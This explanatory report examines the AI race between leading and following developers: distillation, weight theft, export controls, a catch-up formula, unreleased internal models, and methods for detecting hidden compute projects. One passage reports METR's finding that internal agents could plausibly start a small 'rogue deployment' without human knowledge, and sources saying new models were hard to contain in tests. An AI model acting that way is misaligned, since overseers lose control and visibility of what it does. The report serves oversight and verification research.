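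How well distillation works depends on the size of the model being trained. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Distilled models can also do well on the skills they copied but badly on others. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also has to learn by trial and error, which takes compute and carefully built training tasks. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

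A leader can block this route by keeping a model to itself or selling it only to customers it trusts, but followers can still learn from the models already on the market.

### Stealing weights and secrets

A follower that steals a model's weights skips the training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have only the version that existed when it was stolen. But it could use that version for its own research, or distil it without any limits on access. Weights have leaked before. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but they appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after the model was announced.

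Algorithmic secrets (training methods, experimental results and the recipes for preparing data) are easier to steal than model weights. A researcher can memorise some of them, and a list of failed experiments could save a follower months. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stolen methods make every later model cheaper to develop if the follower has people who can apply them, whereas stolen weights give it a single large jump.

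Developers can guard model weights by keeping them on a few closely watched machines and limiting how fast data can leave. Guarding ideas is harder, because researchers need to discuss them. A company that splits its staff into small groups, each knowing only part of the work, leaks less but probably makes discoveries more slowly, which can shrink its lead.

### Chips and export controls

Compute is the leader's most durable advantage, because a follower can't copy it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most of these companies' compute goes to experiments, so a project with more chips is likely to find better algorithms too. As AI takes over more of the research, the extra chips may also make the project's lead compound.

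The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China makes too few of its own to replace them. Ho thinks this will probably keep the capability gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening. Chinese companies can still rent foreign chips through cloud services or smuggle them in. Over a longer period, the gap will depend largely on how quickly China's own chip industry improves.

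So far, followers have stayed closer than a tenfold difference in chips might suggest. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. The joint British and American tests showed that Kimi K3 was still well behind in those cyber capabilities. But its developer came close in some other areas with much less compute, in large part because of better algorithms.

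### How long a smaller project needs

A simple formula shows how better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose the leader has just trained the world's best model and a follower can afford only a fraction *f* of the compute it took. Each year, better methods and data divide the compute needed for a model of that quality by a factor *e* (an ordinary variable here, not the mathematical constant). The follower can afford such a model once the requirement has shrunk to its own budget:

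years needed = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*e*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a tenth of the leader's compute and *e* = 3, the wait is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.1 years. The table gives the wait in months for several values.

| Follower's share of the leader's compute | *e* = 3 | *e* = 6 | *e* = 16 | *e* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| One tenth | 25 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| One hundredth | 50 | 31 | 20 | 13 |

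Export controls work by lowering *f*, so the first row also shows how long they can delay a follower. Halving its compute delays it by 8 months if *e* is 3 but by only 2 months if *e* is 60.

The formula assumes that the follower learns of each improvement immediately, and leaves out the months that training takes. It also holds the follower's compute constant. If that compute grows by a factor *g* each year, ln(*e*) becomes ln(*e* × *g*). A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and triples it every year would need just under 10 months to catch up at *e* = 6, down from 15.

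After those 15 months the follower has a model as good as the leader's old one, but the leader can use the same improvements in the meantime and will probably have bought more chips. If both expand their compute at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind indefinitely. To catch up fully, it needs a larger share of the compute or better methods than the leader's, unless the leader stops. If the leader does pause, the table shows roughly how long it would stay ahead, although *e* might fall if the follower had been relying on the leader's discoveries.

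The measured gaps provide a rough check. For a follower with a tenth of the compute to stay only six months behind, *e* × *g* must be about 100. If compute tripled each year, *e* would be about 33. This suggests that *e* is high, but the tenfold gap in total spending may not match the gap in compute used for particular models, and benchmarks may overstate the followers' capabilities.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

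The value of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text, and let both count for more each year to represent better algorithms. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Several other estimates are close. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

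The figure of 6 is Epoch's main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it covers more than pre-training. The researchers relied on just 12 of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. A more direct method in the appendix gave results from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they considered it unreliable.

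The two highest values come from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it measures how fast the smallest amount of compute that any model had used to reach each score fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60. The author's own best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the value lay between 2 and 200. Across that range, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait between 5 and 40 months to reach the same score.

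Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. MIRI's analysis counts everything that helps a follower match an existing model, including distillation, as the formula requires. Subtracting extra months for distillation when using 16 or 60 would therefore count it twice. These values would be misleading as estimates of how fast the leader's own research is improving, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

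The high estimates are also fragile. MIRI's yearly rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, and a commenter on the post argued that such a wide spread made the method untrustworthy. In reply, the author removed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, which lowered the average from about 60 to 44 but left the median at 16. Newer models may have trained on material resembling the tests, and reasoning models get some of their performance from extra compute used when answering, which a count of training compute leaves out.

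A leader that wastes compute can inflate estimates of how quickly efficiency improves, as Epoch's data show. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored almost as high as GPT-5, from August 2025, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Taken alone, that pair implies that efficiency was improving more than a hundredfold per year. But an Alibaba model released two weeks before GPT-5 had already come within about 4 points of its score with a fourteenth of the compute, which means much of the difference in efficiency existed when GPT-5 was released.

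A comparison within one company is cleaner. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one was better and used about a tenth of the compute, which implies that compute efficiency improved roughly 40× per year. This is only one pair, and the author chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient.

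A value of 3 looks too low for followers, as even the commenter who criticised the method agreed, but any more precise figure would be a guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some results by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would help explain why distillation works so well, since a rival's model is a cheap source of good data.

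### What small projects can do

A project with 1% of the leader's compute can still reach any fixed level of capability, including a dangerous one, even though it won't win a race against a leader that keeps advancing. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today. Two years later it would take about 11,000 at *e* = 3, or about 400 at *e* = 16. More projects could then train such a model, and the smaller ones would be much harder to find by tracking chips.

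Running a capable model also gets cheaper. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI regards the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders have less of that time when *e* is high.

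The formula also assumes that improvements reach everyone. If a small project found a way to cut its training compute tenfold and kept it secret, it could match a project with ten times as many chips. A rival that had counted the small project's chips correctly would still underestimate it.

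## Hidden progress inside known projects

Rivals can misjudge even the best-known AI companies, because the models a company sells are not always the best it has. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Most of this is anonymous testimony, but several events of 2026 support it.

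### Models the public could not use

Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic then gave access only to about 50 partners, because it thought the model's hacking skills made a public release too risky. One of the partners was Google, a direct competitor. Other rivals had to rely on the scores Anthropic published. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares these with the scores of public models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Mythos Preview scored 94.5%, almost level with the 94.3% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

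Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, to have more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Until then, anyone who judged the company by its public models saw an older generation than the one it had internally.

Outsiders have also seen the work of models they couldn't use. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts produced with an unreleased model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof.

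### What assessors found inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined some internal models directly for its Frontier Risk Report, which was published in May 2026 and covers February and March. It had access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' AI agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

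METR also concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. So a company may not know everything its internal models are doing. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual practice of assessing each model when it goes on sale, which is too late if staff have already used the model for months.

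In November METR published a closer study of Anthropic, based on an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

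The internal models' scores make it hard to read that trend as a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The public models alone could be read that way, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Including the internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

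Even this look inside was late and incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that judgement almost four months after 15 July.

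### The arithmetic of a misjudged lead

Suppose project A's best public model is 4 months ahead of project B's, and A's internal model is 3 months ahead of A's public one. A's real lead also depends on how far B's internal model is ahead of B's public one:

real lead = public lead + A's hidden progress − B's hidden progress

| B's hidden progress | A's real lead |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months |
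| 6 months | 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 month |
| 8 months | 4 + 3 − 8 = −1 month (A is behind) |

If both sides hide the same amount of progress, the two terms cancel and the public gap is correct. Otherwise, each month of error in estimating B's hidden progress produces a month of error in the estimated lead.

A and B can both believe they are losing. Suppose B's hidden progress is 6 months, so A is 1 month ahead. A knows its own hidden progress is 3 months but thinks B's could be anywhere from 1 to 8, so A could be anywhere from 1 month behind to 6 months ahead. B knows its own 6 months and is equally unsure about A's hidden progress, so it arrives at the same range for A's lead. If each plans for its worst case, A acts as if it were 1 month behind and B as if it were 6 months behind.

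A realistic range for how long progress stays hidden is 1 to 8 months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates that OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for 10 months before releasing it in September 2024. The idea behind o1 was older. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, dates the first results that convinced him to mid-2023. Anthropic, by contrast, published Mythos Preview's scores within six weeks of giving its staff access.

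These delays can overstate or understate hidden progress. A company might keep a large model internal for six months but use it to train a cheaper one that it sells, in which case its public product would be less than six months behind. But if A's research runs 1.9 times as fast as B's, B needs 5.7 months to cover what A does in three, so a three-month delay can hide 5.7 months of work for B. A delay that stays constant in calendar time therefore hides more progress as research speeds up.

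### Unreleased Chinese models

When project B is Chinese, American observers have less evidence. METR's two studies covered only American companies, and Epoch AI measures gaps between released models, so neither source gives a figure for B's hidden progress.

Chinese companies have surprised their American competitors before. Buck recalls that DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies. These employees knew their own models well and already knew of DeepSeek, but still underestimated it.

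Chinese companies probably hold models back for less time than American ones, because a follower needs customers and attention and gains little by withholding a model that is weaker than products already on sale. If so, the real American lead is longer than the gap between public releases. But this reasoning applies only to a company that knows it is behind. A Chinese developer that had overtaken the Americans, or whose government wanted a model for military use, would have good reason to conceal its progress.

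### Why developers withhold models

Developers most often cite safety as their reason for keeping models internal. Mills's sources said that the newest internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A leading developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public may still use it to build the next one.

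Withholding a model also protects it from distillation. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to withhold their largest models for this reason and sell cheaper versions distilled from them. A withheld model could still be stolen, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders would find it especially hard to judge what a thief could do with a model they had never been able to assess.

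A company that keeps a strong model to itself also has a research tool its rivals lack, and it doesn't have to use scarce chips to serve customers. Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" in drafts that leaked before the launch. R&D World argues that a shortage of compute probably influenced the decision to restrict Mythos, alongside the danger of hacking. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because a company short of chips and a company worried about safety would both limit access.

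A developer can also benefit from hiding that a method works, since rivals who don't know this may not try it. OpenAI was at first secretive about using trial and error to train models to reason. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. If that is true, OpenAI underestimated its lead.

A developer that keeps a model internal earns nothing from customers and learns less about what the model can do. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and in Sytsma's model a lead grows partly through what a developer learns from wide use. Secrecy may also make staff unhappy. Researchers can't show their best work to colleagues elsewhere, and some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Unhappy employees may leave for a competitor or talk to journalists.

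Buck thinks competition is now too strong for OpenAI to hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. But he expects a company to hold models back if its AI speeds up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company could release just enough to stay ahead of rival products and keep the rest internal. Judging by public models, the race would then look close even as one project pulled away. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, but public release would be more reassuring because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, a company's internal use of AI determines which public systems appear later, and when.

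### Which signals outsiders can read

Published results are hard to fake when others can check them. A verified proof of a hard theorem shows that someone with access to the model could produce it, whatever the developer claims. It doesn't show how much human help or computing time the proof took, or how good the model is at anything else. Benchmark scores cover more skills but depend on the developer's honesty and choice of tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic published no false-positive rate for Mythos Preview's hacking tests, so readers couldn't tell how often the model reported flaws that weren't there.

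On 22 November 2026 OpenAI went further and published a measurement that companies usually treat as a trade secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the *log-perplexity* of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model with which OpenAI began to solve open mathematics problems about 0.76, where lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave the correct tokens rose from 37% for the first model to 47% for the last. The published curve includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2, so rivals can see part of OpenAI's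 hidden progress. Pachocki acknowledged that this disclosure would help competitors but thought shared safety standards were more urgent.

Microsoft then reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that most companies can't make that comparison. The measure also covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period at later stages of training. A rival that relied on log-perplexity alone would have missed that progress.

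Leaks can be accurate, but nobody can count on them happening. In March 2026 a faulty setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including drafts announcing Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported the contents by 27 March, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model. The leak shortened the detection lag from six weeks to about a month. Gossip is a steadier source. Buck guesses that an insider's private information is worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He knows unusually many people at the companies, so a foreign government without informants would probably do worse, and he expects people to gossip less as the stakes rise.

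A company's compute purchases roughly indicate what it could train, but not what it has trained. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival that tracked only Anthropic's chips would have missed it. Changes in how a company uses its chips can reveal more. In March 2026 OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora and said it needed the chips partly for an unreleased model called Spud. Few companies explain such decisions so openly, and a company could make the same cut only to give paying customers more capacity.

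Hiring is a weaker signal. Job advertisements can show that a company is moving into chip design or biology, usually months before there are results, but they are poor evidence of how good its current model is. Headcount will become even less informative if AI takes over more of the research.

Most of these signals can show only that B has at least a certain capability. In the formula, they raise the minimum for B's hidden progress and so reduce the longest lead A could have. To be sure it is ahead, A needs a maximum for B's hidden progress, which it can't infer from B's silence. A count of B's chips gives a loose maximum at best, and it leaves out any chips A hasn't found.

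## How an undeclared project might be found

A hidden project large enough to compete with the leading AI companies would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, somewhere to house and cool them, and as much electricity as a city. It would also involve many people who knew at least part of the secret. A rival government can look for any of these. With current methods it would probably find a very large site, especially during construction, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

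### What a large project needs

Researchers often measure a project's size in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly what 120,000 American homes use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total at about 150 MW, with about 70 MW for the chips and the remainder for the rest of the servers and the network. A cluster of newer, denser chips might need 200 MW.

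Few data centres are that large. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as 335 to 1,325, and warns that the estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many Chinese and company-owned sites. Construction has also continued since then. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), published by the business intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. Anyone looking for a secret site in China has to tell it apart from these.

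A large cluster also needs technicians close by. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many network repairs are done by hand, such as unplugging and cleaning a connector. Researchers are scarcer than technicians. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI.

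Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which shrinks the physical footprint of the training run. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year as the year before. With these chip gains and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the low estimate that Scher and Thiergart use, a training run that needs 130 MW would need about 6 MW two years later.

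### Satellite and infrared images

Ordinary satellite photographs show buildings, substations, generators and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses them to check companies' claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

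Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counted the cooling units at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis and estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW; the published figure was 300 MW. That is accurate enough to distinguish a huge site from a medium one, but photographs don't show which chips are inside or what they are used for.

Analysts already knew about both sites. The Federation considers photographs poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones can look like other industrial buildings. It sees a better chance during construction, when earthworks, foundations and steel frames change the landscape, than after opening, when little changes on the outside. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which gives analysts many opportunities to notice one.

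Smaller sites are harder to recognise, mainly because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Typical cooling | What else has similar cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
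| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Many ordinary commercial buildings |

One analysis concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in 10,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 100 false leads.

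Infrared sensors measure heat, which chips give off whenever they run. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues find this method particularly promising because so much heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have both visual and infrared searches running within a year, assuming a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their timetable covers only how soon the searches could start, not how much they would find. The sensors are improving, and in March 2026 the company SatVu launched an infrared satellite that can make out details 3.5 metres across. The Federation still lists infrared monitoring of data centres as a subject for future research.

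Water and rock can both weaken the heat signal from a data centre. Teague and colleagues found that infrared sensors would probably miss one on the seabed unless the water was shallow and calm. Its construction would be much more conspicuous, because only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Repairs would be so difficult that the researchers think a secret site is more likely to be on land, either underground or disguised as ordinary industry. Intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but these may not distinguish a data centre from a bunker.

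### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls after working hours. Utility records can reveal this steady demand even when the building looks ordinary. Wasil and colleagues point out that analysts could roughly estimate how much computation a site performs from the energy it uses. They expect such estimates to catch only large violations.

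Many other customers have the same flat demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and the largest use up to 500 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. An unexplained 150 MW load would give investigators a short list of sites to check, but a 0.1 MW load would look like those of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

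Getting access to utility records is the bigger difficulty. A government can ask its own utilities for them, but it would have to obtain a rival's through an agreement or by spying. The records also leave out any site that generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on the scale a large cluster needs, so a military project might not depend on the public grid.

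### Chip, customs and supplier records

AI chips are easier to trace through sales than through the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch has located the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for very large sites.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and a very high one. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be only 0.5% of the world's stock, so ruling it out would require records that account for more than 99.5%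 of all chips.

Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for imports of chips and other equipment to a region that far exceed what its declared data centres need. The United States already checks on buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery, under its Blue Lantern programme, and could check on buyers of AI chips in a similar way. Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself, so as China's chip industry grows, they will become less useful to its rivals.

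Building a data centre also involves many suppliers. Strider and SCSP identified 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres, and any of them might hold an invoice, a permit or a delivery note. Banks may notice large payments too, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could be searching financial records for AI projects within a year. Most individual purchases are weak evidence of an AI project, since any data centre needs transformers and chillers. A combination of purchases for the same address, such as chips, high-speed networking and cooling, would be much stronger evidence.

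### Why researchers prefer to track chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track every chip from the factory than search for the buildings where chips end up. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data centre. Cameras and guards could then make sure it stays there.

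Tracking chips would also be less intrusive than inspecting every large data centre. In 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Some of that work is secret, and governments would resist letting foreign inspectors into buildings that run classified networks.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register of chips and their locations in less than a year, while chips that report their own location would take two to four years. One design measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area, though not to a particular building. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but Scher and Thiergart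 doubt that today's chips could protect that key against a determined state.

Tracking works best for chips not yet made. Once inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for those made earlier, but that stock is growing quickly. Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in 2024, and Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 20.2 million two years later. Their definitions of these chips may differ, but each year that tracking is delayed still leaves many more to find.

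Chip tracking also needs cooperation from the countries where the chips are made. The United States can ask Nvidia for its sales records, but it can't station inspectors in a Chinese chip factory without China's consent. A government in an unrestrained race would therefore have to rely more on satellites and spies, which researchers trust less for finding undeclared projects.

### Training spread over many sites

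A project is harder to find by searching for buildings if it doesn't need one large building. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their results constantly, which is easiest when they are in the same place. In *distributed training*, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites combine what they have learned at intervals. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres in this way. Newer methods exchange results less often, so the sites can use slower connections.

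Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, too little for Clymer's classifier to recognise it. A state could afford this even if it cost 30% more than a single site. They expect large-scale distributed training to become practical, but some of their evidence comes from small academic experiments and some from Google, which had a very fast private network. Neither shows that 20 secret sites could train a leading model efficiently.

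More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search has a 70% chance of finding one large site. If the project is instead split into 20 small sites, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the chance per site is only 2%, the chance of finding at least one falls to 33%. Splitting a project up therefore helps to hide it only if small sites are much harder to find. The evidence on satellite images suggests they are, although every extra site needs its own staff and suppliers. Investigators who found one 6 MW site might also not realise that it was part of a larger project.

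Some research needs very few chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would eventually have to test its discoveries with more compute to be sure of them.

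### Inspections

Only inspectors inside a site can count its chips. They can also compare the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need, to detect any undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart think that inspections are technically possible now, without new hardware. The obstacle is political, because the inspected country has to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

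Routine inspections cover only the sites a country has declared. To find a hidden project, inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites and some reason to choose a particular one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, already uses satellite images to help plan its inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever made such a demand, so the procedure is untested against a government with something to hide.

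A country's refusal to admit inspectors would be suspicious but ambiguous, because it might be protecting a secret AI project, an ordinary weapons laboratory or a company's trade secrets. Negotiators can reduce the ambiguity by agreeing beforehand that refusal itself counts as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear inspections as a precedent for treating a lack of cooperation as a sign of guilt.

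### People who know about the project

Insiders can report things that satellites cannot show, such as a project's purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even setting up a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. It proposes interviewing such people, rewarding whistleblowers and running sting operations against anyone trying to set up an unmonitored cluster.

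Rewards for whistleblowers have worked in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. American law protects these informants, but an engineer in a secret military programme may risk prison and have no safe way to contact anyone abroad. Scher suggests anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews, so that employees don't have to come forward on their own.

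The more insiders a project has, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each insider independently has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so. With 2,000 insiders, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 200, it is about 18%. These figures are invented, and a careful project would choose people unlikely to talk, but the example shows why automation makes leaks less likely. As AI takes over more of the research, a project needs fewer people, and copies of a model are much harder to find than researchers.

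Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but are unsure how effective they would be. The effectiveness of interviews is also uncertain, because some people lie well and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Insiders can also be mistaken or invent stories for money, so investigators would need to confirm a tip by other means. Intelligence services have searched for secret weapons programmes for decades, with mixed results.

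### A suspicious site near Beijing

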